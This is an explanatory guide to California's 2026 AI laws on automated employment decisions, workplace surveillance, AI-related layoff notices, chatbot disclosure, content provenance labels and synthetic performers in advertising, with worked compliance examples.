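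The unions replied that the bill lets employers keep their software as long as a human oversees decisions to discipline or fire. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20% of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. This is a single survey by a résumé company, so it is only a rough guide to how common the practice is.

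The final text addresses some of the business groups' concerns by defining an ADS, listing exclusions, dropping coverage of contractors and removing the workers' right to sue. But it doesn't define "solely", "primarily" or "disciplinary", so SHRM's complaint still applies. Until a court or the Labor Commissioner clarifies these words, an employer can write its own definition of discipline and apply it consistently. A cautious definition would include any written warning, suspension, demotion or loss of pay that the employer imposes for conduct or performance. It would cover cutting someone's shifts because of a low score, but not a routine shift change for business reasons.

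### Example: software flags 40 of 900 warehouse workers

Suppose a company employs 900 people at a warehouse in Fresno. Its scheduling software gives each worker a reliability score based on lateness, missed shifts and idle time. In August 2027, the software recommends dismissing the 40 people with the lowest scores. Before seeing the list, the managers had not planned to dismiss any of them, so the company should assume that it is relying primarily on an ADS.

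SmarterArticles quotes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Under SB 947, the ability to override would not be enough, because a human has to corroborate each decision.

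The company in Fresno assigns the cases to two human resources managers who understand the score and have authority to reject a recommendation. They compare the clock and scanner records with leave approvals and repair logs, read supervisors' notes and ask each worker for an explanation. At 45 minutes per case, the review takes 30 hours. It produces five groups:

- Seven workers missed shifts while on protected sick leave, which California employers may not count against them.
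- Four used a faulty scanner that recorded idle time while they were working.
- Six have conflicting records that the reviewers cannot resolve.
- Five have accurate scores but no earlier problems, and receive written warnings.
- Eighteen have accurate scores and repeated unexplained absences, and lose their jobs.

The company may not use the output against the first 17 workers. The other 23 receive a post-use notice with the decision. If idle time reflects a productivity quota, the reviewers must also check California's warehouse quota law, which bars employers from disciplining workers for missing a quota that kept them from taking breaks or using the bathroom.

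The reviewers should also look for patterns across the whole list. Suppose the software flagged 22 of the 300 workers who are 40 or older (7.3%) and 18 of the 600 younger workers (3%). This gap does not prove age discrimination, but the company needs to find the cause before it dismisses anyone. For example, the idle-time measure might penalize people who work in a slower part of the warehouse.

Now suppose one manager approves all 40 dismissals in 12 minutes, or 18 seconds each. The company sends 40 notices stating that a human corroborated the software's output. One of the workers who was on sick leave calls the contact person, who cannot explain the decision. The worker then requests a description of her data, learns that the software counted her leave as missed shifts, and complains to the Labor Commissioner, who asks for the review records. The software's log shows the 18-second approvals,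 and the personnel system shows that the manager never opened a file. The manager also accepted every recommendation, including four based on data from a scanner with an open repair ticket.

The company now has to prove that it complied, but its notices don't match its logs. The civil penalty would be $20,000 at one violation per worker, or $40,000 if the commissioner counted the failed review and the false notice separately. Punitive damages and attorney's fees could cost much more. The company could also face a CCPA case, because the manager never analyzed the output. If it had treated the manager's approvals as human involvement and therefore skipped the preuse notice and the opt-out or appeal, it would have broken the CCPA's rules.

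## Monitoring workers and reporting layoffs caused by AI

SB 947 applies when an employer acts on a score or recommendation from software. AB 1883 and AB 1331 apply when an employer collects data about its staff. SB 951, which concerns jobs that software replaces, adds information about AI to the notices that employers send before mass layoffs. AB 1883, AB 1331 and SB 951 take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before SB 947's duties begin.

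### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

AB 1883 bars employers from using workplace surveillance tools with AI on employees to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The bill adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the Labor Code, and CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces its text.

A workplace surveillance tool is any system, app or device that collects data on employees' activities, communications, biometrics or behavior by means other than a person's direct observation. Cameras, call recorders, GPS trackers and time-tracking software all qualify. Employers may keep using these tools as long as they don't use AI for either of the two banned purposes. For example, a supervisor may listen to a recorded call and decide that the agent sounded irritated, but the employer may not use AI to make that judgment.

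Neural data comes from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system. For example, an EEG headband produces neural data by reading electrical activity in the brain. The definition excludes anything inferred from other information, such as an estimate of tiredness based on how someone steers a truck.

The law does not define "emotional state". Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) says the law targets tools for measuring whether someone is concentrating, tired or stressed, but the law's text mentions none of these. Stress is the easiest of the three to call emotional, while tiredness is more of a physical state. The European Union already bans most emotion monitoring at work, according to the trade publication HR Dive, and the recitals to its AI Act exclude pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion. California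 courts don't have to follow that distinction, but it is a reasonable starting point for a policy.

The safety clause is also unclear. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Tobey and colleagues read this as an exception that lets a tool infer emotions if its purpose is safety. On a narrower reading, the condition at the end applies to safety tools too, so they must also comply with the ban. The bill's history supports both readings. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an early version allowed safety tools only if their AI did not infer emotions. A later version exempted safety uses outright, and the final law has neither wording. An employer that relies on the clause should record the hazard it is addressing and avoid using the tool's output in performance reviews.

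AB 1883 restricts no other monitoring, contrary to some summaries. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* mentions "other specified forms of workplace monitoring", which fits earlier drafts of the bill. Those drafts also covered inferences from the way people walk, facial recognition used for discipline, and guesses about religion, disability or veteran status, but legislators removed all of these.

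### AB 1331: workplace bathrooms

AB 1331 bars employers from using any surveillance tool to monitor employees in a workplace bathroom, unless a court orders it. The tool does not need to contain AI, although press coverage and the sponsoring unions described this as a ban on AI surveillance. The ban covers ordinary GPS trackers and body-worn cameras, but not smoke detectors, carbon monoxide detectors or weapon scanners.

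Employees also gain a right to leave surveillance tools behind when they enter a bathroom. CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) sets out the exceptions:

- The right does not apply to employees who must remain available during meal or rest periods under federal law or existing state law.
- An employer may require staff to carry a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or access to a locked bathroom, as long as the device cannot detect or record audio or video and has no AI built in or attached.
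- The employer is not at fault if an employee voluntarily takes a device inside.
- The employer may check surveillance tools for a "one-time entry and exit".

The last exception appears to allow a badge reader on the door. It is less clear whether an employer can total each person's bathroom minutes over a month, so a cautious employer will not do so.

Section 435 of California's Labor Code already prohibited audio and video recording of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. AB 1331 extends the ban to location trackers, handheld scanners and other devices that record neither audio nor video. It does not cover break rooms or off-duty hours. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) wrongly includes them, but the chaptered text further down the page is correct.

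Both surveillance laws have the same exemption as SB 947 for aircraft, defense, national security and space work under federal rules or contracts. The exemption covers only that work, so a defense contractor's customer service department would normally not be exempt.

### Taking an inventory of monitoring tools

To list its monitoring tools, an employer can start with its software purchases, then ask the people who manage buildings, vehicles and employee benefits, because they often buy such tools without involving the IT department. For each tool, the list should record what data it collects, whether it uses AI, what it reports about employees, who sees the results and whether staff carry it into bathrooms. The employer should ask vendors in writing about any output labeled "sentiment", "tone", "engagement" or "stress", and ask again after major updates, which can switch on new features.

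Staffing agencies and outsourced call centers belong on the list too, because both laws define "employer" as broadly as SB 947 does.

| Product | Check under AB 1883 | Check under AB 1331 |
|---|---|---|
| Call-center scoring | Does it judge the agent's mood or tone? | Can agents leave wireless headsets outside? |
| Driver cameras | Does it label drivers angry or stressed, or only detect closed eyes and phone use? | Can drivers leave body-worn devices outside? |
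| Wellness wearables | Does it produce mood or stress scores that the employer uses? | Can staff take it off? |
| EEG headbands | Does it collect neural data? If so, only the safety clause could permit it | Can staff take it off? |
| Badges and scanners | Usually no issue | Does it have a microphone, camera or AI? |

Software that scores call-center workers needs the closest look. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software designed to score her empathy. Empathy is not clearly an emotional state, but if the software bases the score on how warm or upset an agent sounds, it is hard to argue that it doesn't infer emotion. A tool that only checks whether the agent apologized or confirmed the patient's name carries much less risk.

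Some products score the caller's mood instead. The ban refers to "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a caller's, but it applies only if the employer uses the tool "on employees". Software that routes angry callers to a senior agent probably falls outside the ban. If the company uses callers' moods to rank its agents, a regulator has a reasonable case that the ban applies.

The main risk with wearables is relying on employee consent, because AB 1883 has no exception for employees who agree to monitoring. If a company pays for a fitness watch but only the wearer can see the stress score, the company can argue that it is not using a surveillance tool. That argument is much weaker if human resources receives a stress report for each team.

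### Penalties, objections and the governor's messages

Both surveillance laws have the same enforcement provisions as SB 947, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Neither law defines what counts as one violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that penalties under AB 1883 could add up for each employee, use or incident. For a call center where software scores 50 calls a day for each of 200 agents, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation, but $5 million for a single day if each call did.

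The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that AB 1883 severely restricted safety and management tools, such as productivity and site-access monitoring, and let employees sue. Most of this is not true of the final text. Productivity and access tools remain lawful if they do not infer emotions or collect neural data, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that Senate amendments removed the private right of action. However, the penalty clause still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, so workers' lawyers may test whether this allows some kind of claim.

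Supporters said the bill targeted a small set of practices that the Assembly committee's analysis calls "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". The analysis describes software that uses webcams to track workers' facial expressions and body movements and judge whether they are paying attention. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new worker laws a breakthrough but said much more was needed. She also said employers had faced "literally no rules of the road" on monitoring, which overlooks the state's privacy regulations. AB 1331 met little resistance after legislators narrowed it to bathrooms, and the Assembly approved the final version 61 to 7.

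Governor Newsom's September 30 announcement links to his signing messages on the two surveillance laws. Signing messages aren't binding, but a governor can use them to tell an agency how to carry out a law or to ask legislators for a follow-up bill, as Micheli explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* (2025). Executive agencies generally follow these messages, and the Labor Commissioner is part of the executive branch. Employers should therefore read them alongside the statutes and watch for amending bills in the next session.

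### How California's mass-layoff law works

SB 951 amends the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (Cal/WARN). This law applies to a "covered establishment", an industrial or commercial facility that has employed at least 75 people at some point in the past 12 months. The employer must give 60 days' written notice before any of three events:

- a mass layoff, in which 50 or more employees lose their jobs within 30 days for lack of funds or work
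- a relocation of all or nearly all operations to a site at least 100 miles away
- a termination, meaning that the site closes or nearly closes.

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) counts only employees who have worked for the employer for at least six of the previous 12 months. The law does not apply to seasonal staff, or to certain film, broadcasting and construction crews hired for a single project. An employer also does not have to give notice if a physical calamity or an act of war makes the layoff necessary. The federal notice law has a higher threshold of 100 full-time employees.

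The notice goes to the affected employees, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), the local workforce development board, and the chief elected officials of the city and county. Since January 2026, the notice has also had to state whether the employer will arrange services for the laid-off workers, according to EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026). It must also include contact details for the employer and the local board, and a description of CalFresh, the state's food assistance program.

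An employer that fails to notify employees owes each of them back pay and benefits for up to 60 days or half the number of days they worked there, whichever is shorter. Failing to notify the public bodies can cost up to $500 a day. Employees can sue under Cal/WARN but not under the two surveillance laws.

### What SB 951 adds

The new rules apply when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice, and must include:

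- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category or type of AI system or other technology.

SB 951 leaves the thresholds and the 60-day period unchanged. The original bill would have required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June, the bill applied only to layoffs of 50 or more workers that AI caused "in whole". An attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) describes that version. An employer that still uses that version's test will leave the AI information out of notices that need it.

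The EDD must publish a summary of these notices on its website and post statewide totals every quarter. It must also report to the legislature by January 1, 2028 on how AI affects hiring. The report can recommend whether employers should have to give public notice when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI, which SB 951 does not require.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Supporters could point to a California Assembly committee analysis, which found that policymakers lacked reliable data on when and where AI contributed to layoffs, partly because Cal/WARN had never required employers to state the cause. The data will still be incomplete, because a company that cuts 40 jobs, or leaves posts empty as people resign,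 does not have to report anything.

The penalty for leaving out the AI information is uncertain. SB 951 creates no separate fine, and Cal/WARN's existing penalties apply to employers that fail to give the required notice. A laid-off worker could argue that an incomplete notice doesn't meet the requirement. The employer could reply that everyone received the full 60 days' warning.

### Example: 60 support jobs, a chatbot and a fall in sales

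Suppose an online furniture company employs 220 people at a site in Sacramento, including 150 support agents. The agents handle 30,000 customer contacts a month, or 200 each. Sales fall 20%, and monthly contacts drop to 24,000. In the same quarter, the company introduces a chatbot that resolves 25% of the remaining contacts without an agent. This leaves 18,000, enough work for 90 agents, so the company plans to cut 60 jobs on June 30, 2027.

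The company first checks whether Cal/WARN applies. The site has more than 75 employees, and 57 of the 60 agents have worked there long enough to count, so this is a mass layoff. If 11 of the 60 had been recent hires, only 49 would have counted and the law would not have required a notice. The fall in sales does not excuse a late notice, because Cal/WARN, unlike the federal law, has no exception for unforeseeable business conditions.

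Next, the company estimates how many jobs each cause accounts for. With the fall in sales alone, it would have needed 120 agents and cut 30 jobs. The chatbot accounts for the other 30. If the company counts the chatbot first instead, the chatbot removes 7,500 of the original 30,000 contacts, or the work of about 38 agents. So the chatbot accounts for between 30 and 38 of the 60 jobs.

SB 951 does not define "substantial part". In California injury cases, a "substantial factor" must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, and a court might apply that test here. Causing half the job losses would easily meet it. The company would also have stayed below the 50-person threshold without the chatbot, so it should treat AI as a substantial cause.

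The company sends its notice by May 1, with the required sentence at the top. It reports 38 layoffs of customer support agents in Sacramento, using the higher estimate. It lists the automated functions as answering questions about orders and returns, and describes the technology as a generative AI chatbot. The law does not require the company to name the vendor.

The company should also keep a dated memo from the person who made the decision, with the monthly sales and contact figures, the chatbot's logs, both calculations and the original business case for the chatbot. If the company justified the chatbot by saying it would save 40 agents' salaries, or if executives tell investors that AI has cut support costs, the company will struggle to blame the layoffs on sales alone.

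The answer would change if sales and contacts had fallen by 38% and the chatbot had resolved only 3% of the remaining contacts. The company would still need about 90 agents, but the fall in sales would explain 57 of the 60 cuts. The company could then send an ordinary Cal/WARN notice and keep the calculation in case the state or a former employee questioned it.

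## Telling people when they are dealing with AI

Five of the 2026 laws set out when companies must disclose AI to the public or get a person's consent before imitating them. They cover customer service chatbots, AI-made content, advertisements and likenesses. Only SB 1000, on labeling, is already in force. The other four begin to apply on January 1, 2027.

### Customer service chatbots: AB 1609

The $500 million threshold in AB 1609 is based on gross annual revenue nationally, and the business must provide goods and services to customers. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) defines a customer as a natural person whose account address is in California. A chain based in Ohio with $600 million in revenue therefore has duties toward its California customers, however few they are. The definition of "services" excludes services that offer a free option alongside a paid one, so a music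 app with a free tier may fall outside the law even if it earns billions.

A customer service chatbot is an AI system that converses in natural language, gives human-like answers adapted to the user, and provides service or technical support relating to the sale or delivery of goods or services. A phone menu that plays fixed recordings does not fit this definition.

Under the law, a covered business may never represent a chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Technology Law describes a duty to disclose whenever a customer is talking to a chatbot, which is broader than the law's text. Still, a company that always gives the notice avoids arguing over what a reasonable person would think, which is especially useful if its chatbot has a human name and photograph.

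The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and in the medium the chatbot uses, so a voice assistant needs a spoken notice and a chat window needs a written one. The law does not prescribe the wording or timing, but the safest time is the start of the conversation, before the customer has shared any information.

### The duty to offer a human

During its regular business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where it provides customer service. Despite the law's title, this duty applies even to businesses without a chatbot, such as one that answers its phones with an old-fashioned menu.

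After a customer asks for an agent, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule a call for a specific time within one business day. For a request made at 10:00 on a Tuesday, the deadlines would be 10:15 that morning for a connection or 10:00 on Wednesday for a scheduled call. Once an agent has answered, no single hold should last more than 15 minutes, and the total wait should not exceed an hour. Pharmacies that have a duty to counsel patients may instead return a call within one business hour.

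The 15-minute rule does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A business also does not have to open a channel that it did not offer on January 1, 2027. A company with no telephone support on that date can continue without it if customers can promptly reach an agent some other way. A company that sells online and has a telephone support line must post the number conspicuously on its website.

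"Regular business hours" are defined as the hours when the business customarily provides customer service, including ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. A prosecutor could read those figures as minimums, so a company whose support desk is open six hours a day should get advice on this before January.

### Penalties and exemptions under AB 1609

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law does not specify whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If each does, 200 customers who never reached an agent could cost a company up to $1,995,000.

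A business satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so it should write down its staffing targets and keep its waiting-time data. The business is also not liable for failures caused by emergencies, outages or unforeseen events beyond its reasonable control.

The law exempts consumer reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about health care, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules. It also exempts lines that serve only employees or other organizations. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), a software industry letter sent six days before the final vote, objected that the bill covered business-to-business services. The exemption for business-only lines answers most of that objection, as does the definition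 of a customer as a natural person. The exemption is less helpful to a software vendor that uses one chat window for both corporate clients and individual buyers.

### How the 2018 bot law differs

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. *Senate Bill No. 1001* (California Legislature, 2018) prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

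| Subject | 2018 bot law | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who uses a bot | Businesses above $500 million in revenue |
| Where | Online | Online and by telephone |
| What a prosecutor must show | Intent to mislead, and to deceive about the content | A chatbot presented as human, or a missing notice where customers were likely to be misled |
| Access to a human | None | Required during business hours |
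| Penalty | None in the law itself | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |

The two tests of intent make the 2018 law hard to break by accident. If a chatbot passes for a person but explains a refund policy accurately, the 2018 law probably does not apply, because nobody has been deceived about the policy. AB 1609 does apply if the company is large enough. The 2018 law contains no penalty, so prosecutors have to rely on the unfair competition law.

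AB 410 would have widened the 2018 law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025). The 2018 law therefore still governs ordinary service chatbots at smaller companies, and large companies must follow both. Companion chatbots and AI that communicates with patients have their own disclosure rules.

### AI-made content: the law before SB 1000

The California AI Transparency Act concerns the origin of images, video and audio. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created it and placed duties on a "covered provider", then defined as anyone who produced a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Such a company had to provide three things:

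- a free detection tool that let people check whether the company's own system had made or altered a file
- an optional visible label, called a manifest disclosure, which users could add to their content
- a mandatory hidden label, called a latent disclosure, with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the act from January to August 2, 2026, and extended it to three more groups. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in the content they distribute. From the same day, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required labels. For devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users include a hidden label in what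 they record, and must embed one by default. These duties apply only as far as they are technically feasible and fit widely adopted specifications. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature, the aim is for AI developers to mark content as "fake", device makers to mark theirs as "real", and platforms to show users both.

The act defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but TechInformed notes that the labeling duties cover only images, video and audio. The act does not require companies to label AI-written articles or product descriptions.

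### What SB 1000 and AB 2713 change

SB 1000 rewrites the duties of AI providers, and AB 2713 those of large platforms.

| Subject | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | More than one million monthly users | Any number of users |
| Checking tool | The provider's own detection tool | A "disclosure verification tool", which a third party may run |
| Visible label | Provider had to offer the option | No duty |
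| Hidden label | Four pieces of information | Also whether the system created or altered the content |
| Inspecting data on platforms | Display it, link to it, or offer the content with its data for download | Display it, link to it, or offer the data alone for download |
| Ban on stripping data | Uploaded and distributed content | Also downloaded content |

The removal of the user threshold matters most to small companies, which got no grace period. Being able to send users to a third party's verification tool helps them. That tool must comply with the act, be able to read the provider's labels and be easy to reach from the provider's interface. Any verification tool, whoever runs it, must accept uploaded files and web links, and may not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed.

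SB 1000 drops the visible label because legislators worried that it could conflict with the hidden one. According to the findings in CalMatters' copy of the chaptered text, such conflicts damage trust in content. As a result, viewers will usually learn that an image is AI-made only if a platform reads the hidden label and displays it, or if they check the file themselves.

A provider does not need to label "minor modifications", such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, converting the file format or changing brightness and color. For example, an AI tool that only removes background noise from a recording does not need to add a label. The entertainment exemption now covers only video games. It used to cover services that exclusively provided video games, television, films, streaming or interactive experiences that users had not made.

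SB 1000 replaces a contract clause for licensed systems with a series of deadlines. A provider must tell licensees about their obligations when it grants the license. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If the provider does not receive a satisfactory report, it must inform the Attorney General. The provider does not have to monitor its licensees.

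AB 2713 requires platforms to detect any provenance data embedded in, attached to or "otherwise associated with" content. The last phrase could include a record that the platform has to look up elsewhere. Platforms must show whether provenance data or a digital signature exists, and which AI system or device made or substantially altered the content. But they can ignore data that does not follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The law does not name a standard, but the most likely candidate is Content Credentials, from the industry's Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) still mentions the old user threshold.

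The penalty for breaking the act is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation for providers, platforms and device makers. Thirty days without a verification tool would cost $150,000. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue to enforce the act. A provider that falsely presents its system as exempt assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. Prosecutors cannot continue an older case over conduct that the amended act allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

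### One image, from generator to platform

Suppose a four-person software firm runs an image generator with 30,000 monthly users. In July 2027, a designer at a furniture company uses it to create a picture of a kitchen, brightens the picture, and posts it on a social network with eight million monthly users.

1. **The software firm** embeds the hidden label when its system creates the picture. It also gives users free access to a verification tool, either its own or a third party's.
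2. **The designer** has no duty under the act. Brightening is a minor modification, so the editing software needs no new label either. If she used another company's AI editor to add a window, that company would have to embed a label stating that its system had altered the picture.
3. **The social network** detects the label and tells viewers that AI generated the picture, with the name of the generator. It lets them inspect the details on the page, through a link or in a download.
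4. **The network's engineers** make sure that compression does not delete the data. Image-processing software often discards such data by default, and a platform that knows this about its own software will struggle to claim that it did not strip the data knowingly.
5. **A viewer** saves the picture. The network may not knowingly remove the data from the saved copy, so the viewer can later upload it to the verification tool and get the same answer.

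A hobby forum with 100,000 monthly users is too small to have a duty to read or preserve the label. If the furniture company puts the picture only on its own shopping site, nobody has to show a label there, because a shop is not one of the platforms the act covers.

### Where labels fail

A label stored in a file's metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, survives more kinds of editing, but a determined person can remove it. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* made this objection to AB 3211, an earlier bill that failed, and warned that a forger could strip the watermark, upload the file and have the platform label the fake as authentic.

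The current laws reduce that danger but do not remove it. AB 2713 requires platforms to report what the data shows. It does not require them to call unlabeled content genuine, so a platform should avoid any badge that implies it is. The new cameras in 2028 will create a harder case, because someone could photograph an AI-made picture on a screen and get a file that correctly identifies a camera as its source.

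Each provider's verification tool has to recognize only that provider's content. A negative result therefore means that one system did not label the file, which may still be AI-generated. A newsroom or insurer that checks images will need several tools and other evidence.

Providers must make the hidden label permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only "to the extent it is technically feasible", a phrase the act does not define. A provider should test its labels against cropping, compression, format changes and screenshots, and keep the results, because it may have to show that no better method was available. It must also collect users' feedback on its verification tool and use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve the tool. Platforms do not have to guess whether unlabeled content is AI-made. The ban on deleting digital watermarks described in the Governor of California's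 announcement applies only to large platforms that do so knowingly. The act does not punish ordinary users who remove labels.

### AI-made performers in advertisements: SB 1050

When an advertisement prominently includes a synthetic performer, SB 1050 requires a disclosure that consumers will notice, because a hidden label does not help someone watching a commercial. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026) gives the example of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" created in 2025. Earlier laws covered digital copies of real performers but not invented performers.

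The definition in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) covers a figure, voice or representation that someone has made at least partly with generative AI. It must give a realistic impression of a human performance, and the performer must not be recognizable as any identifiable person. A cartoon animal needs no disclosure. The performer is prominent if it does any of the following:

- demonstrates or illustrates the product in the foreground
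- provides the narration or commercial message, on or off camera
- illustrates or reacts to that narration or message.

The disclosure must use wording close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second phrase would be untrue if a real actor also appeared. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand in its medium, so a radio commercial needs a spoken one.

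It is unclear whether the law covers still pictures. Its definition of an advertisement includes any "digital communication, or other representation", which suggests that it does. But the law also refers to a "performance", and parts of it mention only audio and audiovisual advertisements. A short caption is easy to add, so a company that uses AI-made fashion models should include one.

SB 1050 exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears in a way consistent with the work. It also exempts advertisements that use generative AI only to translate a human performer's words or provide accessibility features.

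The duty applies to a person who both creates an advertisement and causes its publication. When an agency makes a commercial and the brand buys the airtime, each could argue that it did only one of these things. A court is unlikely to accept that neither is responsible, so their contract should state who adds the disclosure and who checks it. Broadcasters and platforms don't have to act until they receive a court order against a particular advertisement. They must then stop showing it in California and accepting payment for it as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible.

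A violation counts as false advertising, which is a misdemeanor and a ground for civil suits. The advertising industry opposed the law, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). Legislators expected a constitutional challenge, so they declared in the law that the disclosure is purely factual, because courts generally accept factual disclosures in advertising more readily than other limits on speech.

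### How New York's law compares

New York was the first state to require ads to disclose AI-generated performers. Its law took effect on June 9, 2026, and McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that it gives individuals no express right to sue. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, while the American Association of Advertising Agencies said it would create uncertainty for brands.

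| Subject | California (SB 1050) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Prominent use of a synthetic performer | Any use that the advertiser actually knows about |
| Audio-only advertisements | Covered | Exempt |
| Disclosure | Wording close to one of two phrases | Conspicuous statement that the advertisement has a synthetic performer |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
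| Media that carry the advertisement | Must obey a court order | Exempt |

Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* points to two differences between the states' rules. California's SB 1050 is limited to "prominent" use, so New York's law can reach an AI-made passer-by in the background whom SB 1050 does not cover. New York's law also requires actual knowledge, while SB 1050 does not, so an advertiser that never asked its agency about AI is in a weaker position in California. Neither state's duty depends on whether the advertisement is otherwise misleading, which Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls a notable feature of the New York law.

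A national advertiser can satisfy both laws with a single policy. The advertiser would use one of California's phrases whenever any realistic AI-made person appears, even in the background, and add a spoken version to audio advertisements that reach California. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) describes New York exceptions for translation and expressive works that closely match California's, so the policy can include them.

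### Copies of real people: SB 1111

If viewers can recognize the person, the company needs consent, and a disclosure is not enough. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code already prohibited knowingly using someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without prior consent. SB 1111 adds that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person, when that person did not actually perform or when someone has materially altered the character of the performance. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the definition excludes sampling, remixing and remastering of recordings authorized by the copyright holder.

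Anyone whose likeness a company uses in this way can sue, not only celebrities. For a child, a parent or guardian must consent. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), a successful plaintiff can recover the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus any remaining profits from the use, and possibly punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's attorney's fees, which should discourage weak claims. A court can also order the company to withdraw the material, normally within two business days. The law firm Pillsbury traces that deadline to SB 683, a 2025 law.

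Political campaigns and coverage of news, public affairs and sports remain exempt. Owners and employees of advertising media are liable only if they knew the use was unauthorized.

SB 1111 also makes a change unrelated to AI. When an employee's photograph appeared incidentally in a company's advertisement, the law used to presume that the company had not knowingly used it without consent. SB 1111 removes that presumption, so employers should get signed consent before staff appear in recruitment videos, brochures or product pages, and should check the material they already have online.

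The law also amends the Penal Code so that crimes of false impersonation include using a digital replica with intent to impersonate someone. A salesperson who cloned a customer's voice to get past a bank's security check could therefore face prosecution. Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 11, in 2025. Unlike SB 1111, that bill would also have required makers of replica tools to warn consumers about misuse.

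The legislative digest describes the change to section 3344 as a clarification. A plaintiff could use that word to argue that the older text already covered digital replicas, so a company should not assume that advertisements from before 2027 are safe.

### Testing one advertisement against both laws

Suppose a company makes a 30-second video for an espresso machine entirely with generative AI. A woman in the foreground makes coffee, an unseen man describes the machine, and six customers sit at tables behind her.

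If nobody can recognize the woman or the man's voice, both are synthetic performers in prominent roles, and the company needs the disclosure. The customers at the tables do not trigger SB 1050 if they just sit there, but they do if they turn and smile at the narrator's words. The company puts "This performance features a synthetic performer" on screen long enough to read. The image generator's hidden label does not satisfy SB 1050, and the company should not count on a platform's AI label either. For a podcast version with only the narrator, the company needs a spoken disclosure in California but not in New York.

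If the marketing team had typed a well-known actress's name into the generator and viewers recognized her, she would not count as a synthetic performer. SB 1050 would still require a disclosure for the anonymous narrator, but not for her. SB 1111 would apply to the use of her likeness instead. The team's prompt would be strong evidence that the company used her likeness knowingly, and a caption saying that AI made the video would not be a defense.

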